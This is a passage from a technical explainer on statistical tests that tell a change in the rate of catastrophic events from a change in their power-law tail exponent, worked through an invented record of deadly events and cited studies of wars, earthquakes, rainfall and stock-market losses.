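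As with the rate, an analyst can look for a change in the exponent at every possible date. According to *Change-point tests for the tail parameter* (Betken, Giraudo and Kulik, 2020), Quintos, Fan and Phillips (2001) seem to have developed the first theory of such tests based on the Hill estimator, and they found changes in the tails of Asian stock market indices.

Betken and colleagues explain the basic idea with a statistic that compares an estimate from the first i observations with an estimate from all n:

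(i/n) × |γᵢ/γₙ − 1|,

where γ = 1/α is the extreme value index. The factor i/n gives less weight to estimates from the first few observations, which are very imprecise. If the date is unknown, the analyst calculates the statistic for every i above some minimum and takes the largest value. Applied to daily values of the S&P 500 stock index in 2008, their test placed a change one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy protection.

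For a pure power law, this is Galeano's test in another form, because log severities are exponentially distributed, as the gaps between events are. If the log severities replace the gaps in Galeano's formula, |Dᵢ| equals √n times the statistic above, and the same cut-off of 1.36 applies. In the invented record, the log severities add up to 100 in the first half and 125 in the second. At the midpoint,

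|D| = √200 × |100/225 − 1/2| = 0.79,

well below 1.36. For a change halfway through, the cut-off corresponds to a z of about 2.7, compared with 1.96 when the analyst knows the date in advance.

Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, use a similar cumulative sum without requiring a power law for the smaller observations. Their test has four steps:

1. Take the k-th largest value in the whole record as a common threshold.
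2. Give each observation above the threshold the logarithm of its size divided by the threshold, and give every other observation zero.
3. Add these values in order of date, and find the largest difference between the running total and the total expected if it grew at a steady pace.
4. Divide that difference by √k and multiply it by α/√2. If observations are independent, a result above 1.35 is significant at the 5 percent level.

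They suggest a k of 50 to 100 for 1,000 observations and 100 to 200 for 3,000, but found no clear rule for the best choice. A second version of their test counts the observations above the threshold without using their exact sizes. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, a k of 50 and a fall in α from 3 to 1, this version detected the fall 99 percent of the time when it came halfway through the series and 71 percent when it came a quarter of the way through. The simulated change was much bigger than the one in the invented record, and the series was much longer.

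A significant result from either version doesn't establish that α has changed. Kim and Lee prove that both versions will detect a change in a long enough record if high quantiles, such as the size that one observation in a thousand exceeds, grow by a constant factor. A scale shift makes them grow this way. If every event becomes twice as deadly, α stays the same, but more of the later events pass the common threshold and the running total bends upwards. Dividing by the number of events above the threshold, as the Hill estimator does, removes this effect if the power law already holds at the threshold in both periods. If it doesn't, some other tests guard against a scale shift.

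Tests can also give false alarms when the severities of events depend on one another. Betken and Kulik (2017), in *Testing for Change in Stochastic Volatility with Long Range Dependence*, study two tests, one based on the sum of log sizes and one that compares the rank of every earlier observation with that of every later one. They show that long-lasting dependence typically affects both tests when they are used to look for a change in the exponent. A run of severe events might then reflect a persistent but temporary condition, and a cut-off calculated for independent events would be too low.

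### Trends in the generalized Pareto distribution

A comparison of two periods describes a sudden change. For a gradual one, analysts can let the scale σ and the index γ of the generalized Pareto distribution vary with time:

ln σ(t) = a + bt

γ(t) = c + dt.

The logarithm keeps σ positive. The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood twice, once with d free and once with d set to zero. If γ has no trend, twice the gain in log-likelihood from letting d vary exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time in large samples. The same procedure applied to b tests for a trend in scale.

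Letting the scale vary keeps a scale shift from being mistaken for a change in γ, but it makes the estimate of γ less precise. With n events above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about (1 + γ)/√n, compared with γ/√n when the analyst assumes a pure power law, so it is twice as large when γ = 1. In the invented record, a fall in α from 1.0 to 0.8 is a rise in γ from 1.0 to 1.25. Separate generalized Pareto fits to 100 events on each side would have standard errors of 0.20 and 0.225, and z would be 0.8 instead of 1.6. Analysts therefore often keep γ constant and allow only σ to vary, but then any real change in the tail appears as a change in scale.

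### Why comparing whole distributions says little about the tail

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the severities of events in two periods without assuming that they follow a power law or any other formula. For every size, it calculates the share of events in each period that exceed that size. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With 100 events in each period, this difference must exceed about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level.

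For power laws with exponents of 1.0 and 0.8, the true difference is largest at three times the minimum, or about 3,000 deaths in the invented record, where the shares are 33 and 41 percent, a difference of about 8 points. At a million deaths, the shares are 0.1 and 0.4 percent. That fourfold increase is a difference of only 0.3 points, so it barely affects the result. The test would need about 550 events on each side for a difference of 8 points to reach the cut-off, whereas comparing estimated exponents would need about 155.

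The test does even worse if only the tail changes. With α = 1, one event in a hundred kills more than 100,000 people. If each of those events became ten times as deadly and the rest stayed the same, the two distributions would differ by less than one percentage point at every size. Even a full one-point difference would need about 37,000 events on each side to reach the cut-off.

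## Why does a change in severity usually take longer to detect?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Analysts often aim for a power of 80 percent, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. The length of record they need depends on what has changed and which events they use.

The invented record started with two events a year above 1,000 deaths and α = 1, so an event above a million deaths came once in 500 years on average. Any of three changes would make million-death events about four times as frequent. The event rate could quadruple, α could fall to 0.8 at all sizes, or α could fall to 0.4 but only above 100,000 deaths. Suppose an analyst knows the date of the change and compares periods of equal length before and after it.

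### Four waiting times

The estimated rate and the estimated exponent both have a relative standard error of about 1/√n. The natural logarithm of either estimate therefore has a standard error of about 1/√n, and the difference between the logarithms for two periods has a standard error of √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, so the analyst needs

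1/n₁ + 1/n₂ = (ln R)²/7.85,

where R is the ratio of the two rates or of the two exponents.

If the rate quadruples, ln R is 1.39 and n₂ is four times n₁. The formula gives about 5 events before the change and 20 after it, which takes 2.5 years of records on each side. The approximation is rough for such small counts, but an exact binomial test on 25 events has slightly more power, at 89 percent.

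If α falls from 1 to 0.8, R is 1.25 and ln R is only 0.223. The analyst needs 2 × 7.85/0.223², or about 315 events on each side. Events still arrive at two a year, so this takes 158 years. (The 155 events mentioned earlier for comparing exponents would give only an even chance of a significant result.)

If α falls to 0.4 above 100,000 deaths, ln R is 0.916, and 19 events of that size before the change and 19 after it are enough to detect it. Such events happen only once every 50 years, so the wait is about 950 years.

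An analyst could also ignore the cause and count only million-death events. The analyst again needs 5 events before the change and 20 after it, but the first 5 now take 2,500 years to occur.

| What changes | Events the analyst uses | Number before and after | Years on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate quadruples | All, by count | 5 and 20 | 2.5 |
| α falls to 0.8 at all sizes | All, by size | 315 and 315 | 158 |
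| α falls to 0.4 above 100,000 deaths | Those above 100,000, by size | 19 and 19 | 950 |
| Any of these | Those above a million, by count | 5 and 20 | 2,500 |

### Why small changes in the exponent matter

The rate and the exponent are equally easy to estimate, so the difference in waiting time comes mainly from how much each has to change. A million deaths is a thousand times the minimum, so the share of events above that size is 1,000^−α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.8 multiplies this share by 1,000^0.2, which makes million-death events about four times as common. But the analyst has to detect a fall in α of only 20 percent.

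On a logarithmic scale, the change in α is about a sixth as large as a fourfold change in the rate. The number of events needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of its size on this scale, so the change in α takes about 39 times as many events to detect. Events also arrive faster after the rate quadruples, which shortens the wait to detect that change by a further factor of 1.6. Detecting the change in α therefore takes 158 years, compared with 2.5 years for the change in the rate.

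The wait is longer if the events that become four times as frequent are larger, because a smaller change in α is enough to produce the same increase:

| Deaths exceeded four times as often | New α | Events on each side | Years on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 19 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 122 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 315 | 158 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.85 | 590 | 295 |

A fourfold rise in the event rate has the same effect at every size and always takes 2.5 years to detect.

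The same sensitivity makes the frequency of very large events hard to estimate even when nothing changes. With 100 events, the 95 percent margin of error is about 20 percent for both the rate and α. If α could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the share of events that exceed a million deaths could be anywhere from one in 250 to one in 4,000.

Scale shifts are an exception, because they can be detected quickly. In the earlier example, every event becomes four times as deadly. If smaller events exist below the threshold, the number of events above it quadruples, which can be detected as quickly as a rate shift. If 1,000 deaths is the true lower limit, every event now kills at least 4,000 people. Under the old distribution, the probability of three such events in a row was 1 in 64, and three events occur in only a year and a half.

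### Can a shape shift be seen only in the largest events?

According to *On tail trend detection*, some people say that climate change affects extremes more than averages, so average rainfall may hardly change while heavy storms become more or less frequent. The related claim that a change in a distribution's shape can be seen only in the largest events may be true or false, depending on which part of the distribution changes.

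A change in severity takes longer to detect if the exponent α changes only above 100,000 deaths, because 99 percent of events are smaller than that and keep the same distribution. A single exponent fitted to all the events moves only from 1 to 0.985. Detecting that would take about 77,000 events on each side of the change, or 39,000 years.

If α changes at all sizes, the claim is false. Suppose the record lists every event above 10,000 deaths only as "more than 10,000". The analyst can still estimate α from the exact sizes of the smaller events and the number of larger ones. These data keep a fraction 1 − 10^−α of the information about α, which is 90 percent before the change and 84 percent after it. The wait to detect the change rises only from 158 years to about 181.

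Leaving out the smaller events lengthens the wait much more. The wait is about 300 years if the analyst counts only events above 10,000 deaths, and about 650 years with a threshold of 100,000.

In *Statistical limitations for diagnosing changes in extremes from climate model simulations*, Frei measured how the chance of detecting a change falls as events become rarer. He simulated two samples of 30 yearly maxima and fitted an extreme value distribution to each. The test detected a doubling or halving in the frequency of a once-in-five-years event about half the time, but it detected the same change in a once-in-50-years event less than 20 percent of the time. Tripling the sample size raised the detection rate above 90 percent for the five-year event, but the test still missed most threefold changes in the frequency of the 50-year event. Frei's simulated distributions had thinner tails than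 a power law.

Kim and Lee also found that using too few events can make a change harder to detect. In the simulation described earlier, in which α fell halfway through the series, their count-based test detected the change 99 percent of the time with the 20 largest observations but only 44 percent with roughly the 10 largest.

The very largest events alone provide little evidence of a change in severity. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) measured each war's battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. Of 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945, only the Second World War reached 781, and none of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 did. But even if each later war had a 1 in 362 chance of reaching that level, the probability of seeing none would be 56 percent.

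Lowering the threshold to 52 deaths per 100,000, the level of the American Civil War, adds two earlier wars and reduces the probability of so few large wars to 17 percent. Lowering it to 51 adds only one more war, the phase of the Chinese Civil War that began after 1945, but almost triples the probability, to 47 percent.

Clauset used simulation to estimate how long the period of relatively few large wars since 1940 would have to last before it became statistically significant. He counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which came once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The lower rate would have to continue for about another 100 years. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the difference would become significant only a few decades sooner.

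### What one power law for all sizes assumes

Moderate events provide evidence about the largest ones only if both follow the same distribution. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that, under a single power law, catastrophic wars are not fundamentally different statistically from smaller, more common ones. In the invented record, this assumption shortens the wait for evidence of an increase in million-death events from 2,500 years to 158.

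But over 158 years, the expected number of million-death events is only 0.3 before the change and 1.3 after it. Even for events above 100,000 deaths, the expected number is only about three before and eight after. The analyst would have good evidence that α had fallen among moderate events but almost none that it had fallen among the largest, so the estimate that million-death events had become four times as frequent would be an extrapolation from the moderate ones.

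If a single exponent is fitted to all events, the estimated change in the frequency of million-death events could be too high or too low. If α fell to 0.8 only up to 100,000 deaths and stayed at 1 above that, million-death events would become 2.5 times as frequent, not four times as they would if α fell to 0.8 at all sizes. If α fell to 0.4 only above 100,000 deaths, the single exponent would imply an 11 percent increase when the true increase was fourfold. More data would make the 11 percent estimate more precise but no more accurate.

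Richardson's own results show that the assumption can fail. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports that he described deadly quarrels with two power laws. The density exponent was about 2.4 for events ranging from murders to quarrels with about 1,000 dead, and about 1.5 for larger events, so α was 1.4 and 0.5 respectively. If the first power law continued above 1,000 deaths, one in 16,000 events above that size would kill more than a million people. Under the second, one in 32 would. Predicting the largest wars from small quarrels would therefore underestimate their frequency by a factor of 500.

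*Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* describes a way to check for such a break. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the whole record and measures how far the largest few events depart from it, trying different numbers of events and keeping the biggest departure. The analyst then compares that departure with those found in samples simulated from the fitted distribution. But with only three to eight events above 100,000 deaths in each period, this check could easily miss a real break.

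The analyst can also fit a generalized Pareto distribution in each period and compare the extreme value indices, without assuming a pure power law from 1,000 deaths upwards. By the standard errors given earlier, however, detecting the fall in α from 1 to 0.8 would take about 1,140 events on each side, or 570 years. This method would still assume that one formula covers moderate and very large events. Frei recommends studying moderately rare events alongside extremes, but cautions that the results may not extend to the far tail.

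### Why average severity is a poor monitor

Average severity is a poor measure to track when α is near or below 1, because it depends too heavily on the largest events. In the invented record, with a maximum of eight billion deaths, events above a million deaths contribute 59 percent of the true average, but only one event in a thousand is that large. Nine out of ten records of 100 events would contain none, and their averages would be far too low.

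The average also tends to rise as a record gets longer, because a longer record is more likely to include very large events. With α = 1, a typical average grows by about 2,300 deaths each time the number of events increases tenfold, even though the severity distribution does not change.

Averages for two periods can differ greatly by chance. If each period has 100 events and α stays at 1, there is an 18 percent chance that the largest event in one period is more than ten times the largest in the other. In Clauset's data, the Second World War alone adds 175,000 battle deaths to the average for 95 wars. Clauset warns that averages of power-law data can have long fluctuations that look like trends.

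When α is slightly above 1, the true average is finite but still very hard to estimate. With α = 1.2, the true average is six times the minimum, and the typical error of a sample average of n events shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6). Halving that error takes 64 times as many events, compared with four times as many for data with a finite variance.

The average of the logarithms is much more stable than the average severity. On a logarithmic scale measured from the minimum of 1,000 deaths, a million-death event counts three times as much as a 10,000-death event, instead of a hundred times as much. The maximum-likelihood estimate of α uses the average of the logarithms, so it can be reliable even when the average severity is not.

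### What simulations have found

Simulations of earthquake records confirm that detecting a small change in an exponent takes hundreds of events. Seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter law, in which the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude falls by a factor of 10^b for each extra unit of magnitude. If magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of size, as in Richardson's scale for wars, b equals α.

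Kamer (2014), in *Minimum sample size for detection of Gutenberg-Richter's b-value*, simulated 1,000 earthquake catalogs for each of many values of b. Telling two values apart took at least 95 events when they differed by 0.4, 478 when they differed by 0.2, and 2,345 when they differed by 0.1. The figure for 0.2 is higher than the 315 events calculated above partly because Kamer wanted the test to work for values of b up to 1.4, where estimates are less precise. Many published studies of changes in b had used samples of only 25 to 68 events.

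Apparent trends in small samples may therefore be only noise. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) cites a study of the Parkfield region in which an apparent change in b over time was not statistically significant. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports lower exponents during periods with deadlier events, but acknowledges that the statistical support is weak, partly because there were few events.

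A change in severity is harder still to detect when its date is unknown. Fagan and colleagues tested standard change-point methods on simulated records of 600 events in which α rose from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. If the date were known, about 104 events on each side would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Without the date, most methods failed to find that there was exactly one change, even with 300 events on each side. Many such methods assume a normal distribution or a finite average. The best one made no assumption about the distribution's form, and in its median trial the changes it reported were within 15 events of the true one.

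Published simulations usually study changes in frequency and changes in the tail separately, with effects of different sizes, so their results don't show directly which is easier to detect. *Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula* (2024) includes tests for both kinds of difference between two series. One compares their extreme value indices, and the other compares their scedasis functions, which describe how the relative frequency of extremes varies over time. In some simulations, the scedasis test had low power with 50 or 100 extreme events and did better with 200. A modest change in frequency can therefore also be hard to detect when the analyst uses only extremes.

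*Detection of trends in magnitude and frequency of flood peaks across Europe* examined floods above six thresholds between 1965 and 2005 and found significant trends more often in their frequency than in their magnitude. The tests may have had less power to detect changes in magnitude, or frequency may really have changed more.

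## Which tests tell a change of rate from a change of shape?

An analyst can test for changes in the event rate and the severity distribution together by fitting four models to the same data. In the first model, neither changes. In the second, only the rate changes, in the third, only the severity distribution changes, and in the fourth, both change. The first three models are nested in the fourth, meaning that they are special cases of it.

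### Comparing four models

Suppose the invented record has 100 events in the 50 years before a known date and 140 in the 50 years after it, and the estimates of α are 1.0 and 0.8. The rate has risen from 2 events a year to 2.8. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from letting the rate change is

2[100 ln 2 + 140 ln 2.8 − 240 ln 2.4] = 6.7.

The severity part has the same form, with exponents in place of rates. A single exponent fitted to all 240 events is 0.8727, so the gain from letting α change is

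2[100 ln 1.0 + 140 ln 0.8 − 240 ln 0.8727] = 2.9.

The likelihood splits into a part for times and a part for severities, so letting both change raises the maximized log-likelihood by the sum of the gains from letting each change alone.

| Model | Parameters | Twice the gain in log-likelihood | AIC, relative to no change | BIC, relative to no change | Average time between million-death events after the date |
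|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 173 years |
| Rate only | 3 | 6.7 | −4.7 | −1.2 | 148 years |
| Severity only | 3 | 2.9 | −0.9 | +2.6 | 105 years |
| Both | 4 | 9.6 | −5.6 | +1.4 | 90 years |

A likelihood ratio test at the 5 percent level keeps a term if its gain exceeds 3.84. Here, it selects the rate-only model. Information criteria instead add a penalty for each parameter and select the model with the lowest score. The penalty is 2 under Akaike's criterion (AIC) and ln n under the Bayesian criterion (BIC), which is 5.5 for 240 events. AIC selects the model in which both rate and shape change, while BIC selects the rate-only model.

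The criteria give different results because their false alarm rates differ. If α has not changed, AIC adds a term for a change about 16 percent of the time, and BIC about 2 percent of the time in a record of this size. An analyst who tries several criteria should therefore report the result of each.

If the date of the change is unknown, the analyst can choose it from the event times alone and then test the severities at that date. When severities are independent of times, a date chosen this way is no more likely than any other to separate mild events from severe ones, so the cut-off of 3.84 still applies to the severity term. But the test will probably miss a change in severity that didn't happen at the same time as the change in rate.

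### When the severity term is not significant

In this example, the rate term is significant (p = 0.01) and the severity term is not (p = 0.09), but this does not establish that only the rate changed. If α fell from 1 to 0.8, the severity term would be significant only about 40 percent of the time in a record with 100 events before the change and 140 after it.

The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the later exponent to the earlier one runs from 0.62 to 1.03. If α was 1 before the change, the share of events that kill more than a million people may have changed by anything from a fall of one fifth to a fourteenfold rise.

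Dropping the severity term also changes the forecast a lot. In the rate-only model, million-death events go from one in 208 years to one in 148. In the model where both rate and severity change, they go from one in 500 years to one in 90. The change in rate, which is statistically significant, multiplies their frequency by 1.4, while the estimated change in α, which is not significant, multiplies it by 4.

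To argue that severity has stayed the same, an analyst should decide in advance how large a change would matter, then check that the interval excludes it. If α has not changed, an 80 percent chance of excluding a 20 percent fall requires about 315 events on each side, the same number required to detect such a fall.

### Testing separability

Unlike the four models, tests of separability don't require a formula for the severity distribution or a particular pattern of change. *Testing Separability in Multi-dimensional Point Processes* (Schoenberg, 2003) compares two estimates of the joint intensity, the rate at which events of each size occur at each time.

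The first estimate replaces each event with a small smooth bump that covers nearby dates and sizes, and adds up the bumps. The second estimate, unlike the first, assumes separability. It smooths the dates and the sizes separately, multiplies the two curves and divides by the number of events. If the severity distribution never changes, the two estimates should be similar.

Schoenberg tried six ways of measuring the difference between them, including the largest standardized gap, a log-likelihood ratio, and the squared difference summed over all times and sizes. He then simulated thousands of records from the separable estimate and calculated the same measure for each. The p-value is the share of simulated records that differ from separability by more than the real record does.

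In one of Schoenberg's examples, a steady stream of events with more large events than small ones overlaps with a growing stream that has an even mix of sizes. The total rate therefore rises while the share of large events falls. The model produces about 160 events on average. In one simulated record from it, the summed squared difference gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.11 for the log-likelihood ratio and 0.59 for the largest standardized gap. Schoenberg found the summed squared difference to be the most powerful of the six measures in every non-separable model he tried.

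That measure detects gradual changes well but can miss local ones. In another simulation, each event made events of similar size less likely for a short time. The severity distribution was constantly changing, yet 63 percent of the simulated separable records had a larger squared difference. To catch such changes, Schoenberg stretches and compresses the size scale so that a separable record would look like evenly scattered random points, then checks whether the points are too close together or too far apart.

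He applied both methods to wildfires that burned more than ten hectares in Los Angeles County between 1950 and 2001. The squared difference gave no significant evidence of a gradual change in fire sizes (p = 0.15). With the second method, he found that fires of similar size tended to occur within one to two years of each other. He thought it implausible that the fires caused one another, and suggested that possible reasons included weather and changes in firefighting or ignition.

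Chang and Schoenberg (2010), in *Testing separability in marked multidimensional point processes with covariates*, tested whether the sizes of 513 fires from the same county depended on the time of year. None of 400 simulated separable records, in which size does not depend on time of year, had as large a squared difference as the real one. Small fires were common in summer, while large ones came mainly in the fall. When Chang and Schoenberg tested three seasons separately, the p-values were 0.35, 0.31 and 0.77. The size distribution may be stable within a season, but these tests also had less power because each used fewer fires.

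They also extended the tests to outside conditions such as temperature. The number of fires at each temperature is misleading because very hot days are rare, so they divided each count by the number of days at that temperature, much as analysts divide accident counts by exposure.

Chang and Schoenberg describe a related test that Assunção and Maia published in 2007. It assumes that the true intensity is a separable intensity multiplied by 1 + εg, where g is some pattern of departure from separability, and tests whether ε is zero. The analyst divides the non-separable estimate of the intensity by the separable one at each of the n events. If the estimates agree, each ratio is 1 and the ratios add up to n. The test measures how far the sum is from n, after correcting for any difference in the total number of events that the two estimates imply.

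Another way to get a p-value is to shuffle the data. *Tests for First-Order Separability in Spatio-Temporal Point Processes* (Ghorbani and Vafaei, 2026) provides software that does this to test whether the places of events are separable from their times. To test severity, an analyst would randomly reassign the recorded death tolls to the recorded dates thousands of times. Each shuffled record has the same dates and death tolls as the real one, but no link between them.

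Schoenberg suggested testing the severities of terrorist attacks for separability and pointed to his own method, Assunção and Maia's, and Chang and Schoenberg's. He noted that Clauset and Woodard's assumption of independent draws seemed to conflict with an obvious change over time in one of their plots. He also warned that it can be hard to decide where one attack ends and the next begins.

The largest attacks may have become more frequent even if such a test finds no departure from separability, because the test, like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares whole distributions and reveals little about the tail. If α falls from 1 to 0.8 in the invented record, events above a million deaths contribute only 0.03 percent of the squared difference between the old and new distributions, with sizes on a logarithmic scale. If the test does reject separability, the analyst must still look at the two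 estimates to see which sizes became more common and when.

### The frequency of extremes and the shape of their tail

Other methods use only the largest observations. Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou, in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, allow the distribution to change over time as long as its tails stay proportional. For very large x,

P(observation i exceeds x) ≈ c(i/n) × P(a reference variable exceeds x),

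and the approximation becomes exact as x grows. The fraction i/n shows how much of the record has passed, and c is the scedasis function, which averages 1 over the whole record. If c(0.9) = 2, extremes are twice as frequent nine-tenths of the way through the record as they are on average. Zhou, in *Heteroscedastic Extremes*, calls this assumption "tail comparability".

Multiplying a power-law tail by a constant does not change its exponent, so the model requires the extreme value index γ to be the same throughout the record. An analyst can test this separately from whether c is constant, meaning that extremes are equally frequent at all times. Einmahl and colleagues prove that the estimates of c and γ are independent in large samples, so an error in one does not carry over to the other.

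To test whether c is constant, the analyst applies a test much like Galeano's to the dates of the k largest observations. The statistic is √k times the largest gap between the share of these observations that has occurred and the share of the record that has passed. For independent observations, the 5 percent cut-off is again 1.36. If only 15 of the 50 largest observations fall in the first half of the record, the result is at least

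√50 × |0.30 − 0.50| = 1.41,

so the frequency of extremes appears to have changed.

This cut-off is too low when extremes cluster, and no fixed correction works because clusters vary in size. In *Statistics for heteroscedastic time series extremes*, Bücher and Jennessen (2022) extend the method to dependent data. They find the cut-off by recalculating the statistic many times with random weights on the data. They also offer a quicker test that is slightly less powerful.

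A change in c can come from a change in severity rather than in the rate of events. In one of Bücher and Jennessen's examples, the observations have a tail exponent of 1 and a scale that varies over time, and c equals the scale. More generally, if the tail exponent is α, c is proportional to the scale raised to the power α. With α = 4, doubling every severity makes events above a fixed high threshold 16 times as frequent.

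The meaning of c also depends on what the analyst treats as an observation. If each observation is one month's deaths, c reflects both the rate of events and their scale. If each observation is one event, in order of occurrence, c reflects only changes in severity, because the data omit the gaps between events.

An analyst can distinguish rate, scale and shape shifts by combining three measurements, provided the record includes events of every size and the largest ones follow a power law:

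| | Rate shift | Scale shift | Shape shift in α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of all events | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Count of events above a high threshold | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Tail exponent above that threshold | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

The assumption of a constant γ needs its own test. *Heteroscedastic Extremes* (Einmahl et al., 2013) argues that this restriction is not necessarily bad, since without it there would be no common index to estimate, but still tests it. *Trends in Extreme Value Indices* (de Haan and Zhou, 2020) removes the restriction and lets γ follow a smooth curve. It estimates γ in short windows and adds up the estimates from the start of the record. If γ is constant, the running total should rise in a straight line, so a large enough departure from that line is evidence that γ has changed.

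### How a change of scale can look like a change of shape

If we estimate γ in short windows, a temporary change in scale can look like a change in γ. *Time-Varying Tails* (Li and Peng, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in which γ never changes.

Li and Peng generated 60 records, each with 9,000 independent observations from a power law with γ = 0.25 (α = 4), and doubled the scale for the middle tenth of each record. They then compared two estimators of γ. The first sets a separate threshold for every date and divides by the number of observations expected to exceed it. Its average estimate fell to 0.15 (α = 6.7) around the time when the scale doubled. An analyst using it would have concluded that the tail had become lighter, when every observation in that period was twice as large. Li and Peng's own estimator moved by at most 0.03.

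They also tried a scale that rose and fell smoothly by a factor of up to 1.8. The first estimator varied by about 0.07 in either direction, while theirs again stayed within 0.03 of the true value.

Li and Peng's estimator is a local version of the Hill estimator. To estimate γ at time u, it uses one threshold b for all observations in the window around u:

γ(u) = Σ wᵢ ln(Xᵢ/b) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums cover only the observations above b, and the weights wᵢ are larger for observations closer to u. As in the ordinary Hill estimator, dividing by the actual number of exceedances cancels the effect of scale. If the scale doubles and α = 4, 16 times as many observations exceed b, but the average of ln(X/b) stays at 0.25.

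This cancellation fails when each date has its own threshold. Li and Peng explain that the thresholds do not adjust to the jump in scale at the right time, so some dates have too many moderate exceedances, which make the tail look lighter. When the tail is not an exact power law, or when the scale changes within a short window, their estimator is only approximately immune to changes in scale.

Li and Peng's test of whether γ is constant adds up the squared differences between the estimated curve and its weighted average. Clustering makes the estimates less precise, so periods with more of it get less weight. The p-value comes from simulated power-law records in which γ is constant. Li and Peng designed the test to reject constancy only if γ changes, whereas Kim and Lee's tests can also detect a scale shift.

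### Daily losses on the stock market

Li and Peng applied their method to 9,179 daily changes in the S&P 500 stock index from January 1990 to June 2026. The test did not reject a constant γ (p = 0.22), and their estimates of γ ranged only from 0.22 to 0.42. An ordinary Hill estimate from the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window ranged from 0.24 in the mid-2000s to 0.78 in 2020, which looks like a large change in the tail.

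Large losses tend to cluster, which makes the estimates less precise and weakens the test. Li and Peng therefore divided each day's price change by that day's volatility, estimated with GARCH, a standard model that predicts volatility from recent price changes. After this adjustment, γ varied between 0.14 and 0.31, and the test rejected a constant value (p = 0.019). A second model, in which falling prices raise volatility more than rising prices do, gave p = 0.008.

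The raw losses show how often the market falls by a given amount. The filtered series shows how extreme the changes are relative to the volatility expected that day, and it includes large gains as well as losses because Li and Peng used absolute values. The tail of the filtered series could have changed without any detectable change in the tail of the raw losses.

The evidence from the filtered data also depends on how many extremes the test uses. With 200 extremes for the whole record, p was 0.019, but it rose to 0.106 with 150 and to 0.417 with 100. To check that filtering does not cause false alarms, Li and Peng ran the whole procedure on 40 simulated records with a constant γ. The test rejected constant γ for none of the records in one run and for two in another, but 40 records are too few to rule out a modest excess of false alarms.

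The tail of the raw losses also did not become heavier in crises. The average γ was 0.304 in the crisis periods (2000–02, 2008–09 and 2020) and 0.312 in calm periods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Peng conclude that the apparently heavier tail in ordinary rolling estimates during crises is largely an effect of scale.

They also tested whether tracking γ improves forecasts of the loss that the market should exceed on one day in a hundred. Over 6,656 days, losses should exceed a correct forecast on about 67 days. Losses exceeded a forecast fixed in 1999 on 123 days. Updating the threshold but keeping γ fixed reduced this to 78 days, while updating both reduced it to 87. When each forecast used only the latest 2,500 days of data, updating γ did better, with 75 days compared with 111 when γ was fixed. Most of the benefit came from tracking scale, and whether tracking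 shape helped depended on how much old data the forecast used.

### How much data these tests need

Even with thousands of observations, tests for a changing γ can have little power. In Li and Peng's simulations with 1,000 independent observations, about 100 of which counted as extreme, the test detected a rise in γ from 0.3 to 0.5 halfway through the record 56 percent of the time. It detected a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 only 23 percent of the time. The smaller rise means that α falls by a quarter, slightly more than its fall from 1 to 0.8 in the invented record. Doubling the number of observations and using about 150 extremes raised the detection rates only to 63 and 26 percent.

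Clustering also causes false alarms. Li and Peng simulated data with a constant γ and the kind of volatility clustering found in stock markets. A test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gave them 13 to 14 percent of the time.

Rainfall researchers can get more data by combining measurements from many places. In *Estimating space-time trend and dependence of heavy rainfall*, Ferreira, Friederichs and colleagues (2017) used daily measurements from 68 weather stations in northwestern Germany over 84 years. They analyzed the 3,000 largest values for the cold season and the 4,000 largest for the warm season. They found significant trends in the frequency of heavy rain, though not always in the same direction, and noted that studies of single stations hardly ever find a significant signal. Even with this much data, they assumed that γ was the same at every station and in every year.

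*Spatial dependence and space-time trend* (Einmahl, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory for combining stations in this way. It includes one test for whether the frequency of extremes differs between places and another for whether it changes over time. The theory allows for dependence between stations, since one storm can produce extreme rainfall at several of them.

Records of catastrophes are much smaller. Li and Peng recommend an effective sample of 20 to 40 extremes around each date at which γ is estimated. Clauset's data, which cover 1823 to 2003, contain only about 24 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths. That is barely enough for one estimate, and detecting a change requires at least two. The stock market study used the largest 2 percent of observations as its extremes, which would be only two of Clauset's 95 wars.

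Combining data from several places, as the rainfall studies do, is also harder for catastrophes. World wars and pandemics affect many countries at once, so listing their deaths country by country adds entries without adding independent events. Combining wars with epidemics or industrial accidents would add independent events, but there is little reason to expect these different kinds of event to share a tail exponent. If their exponents differ, a change in the mix could look like a change in γ.

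Catastrophes are too infrequent for an analyst to filter out volatility. A GARCH model can estimate a market's volatility because there is a new price every trading day, including quiet days. With two events a year, an analyst cannot tell whether a severe event came from a period of generally larger events or from a heavier tail.

For a record of about a hundred events, comparing the four models is more realistic because it estimates only one rate and one exponent before and after a date, instead of a whole curve. But it requires a stronger assumption, that a single power law describes every event above the threshold.

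## What can make one kind of change look like the other?

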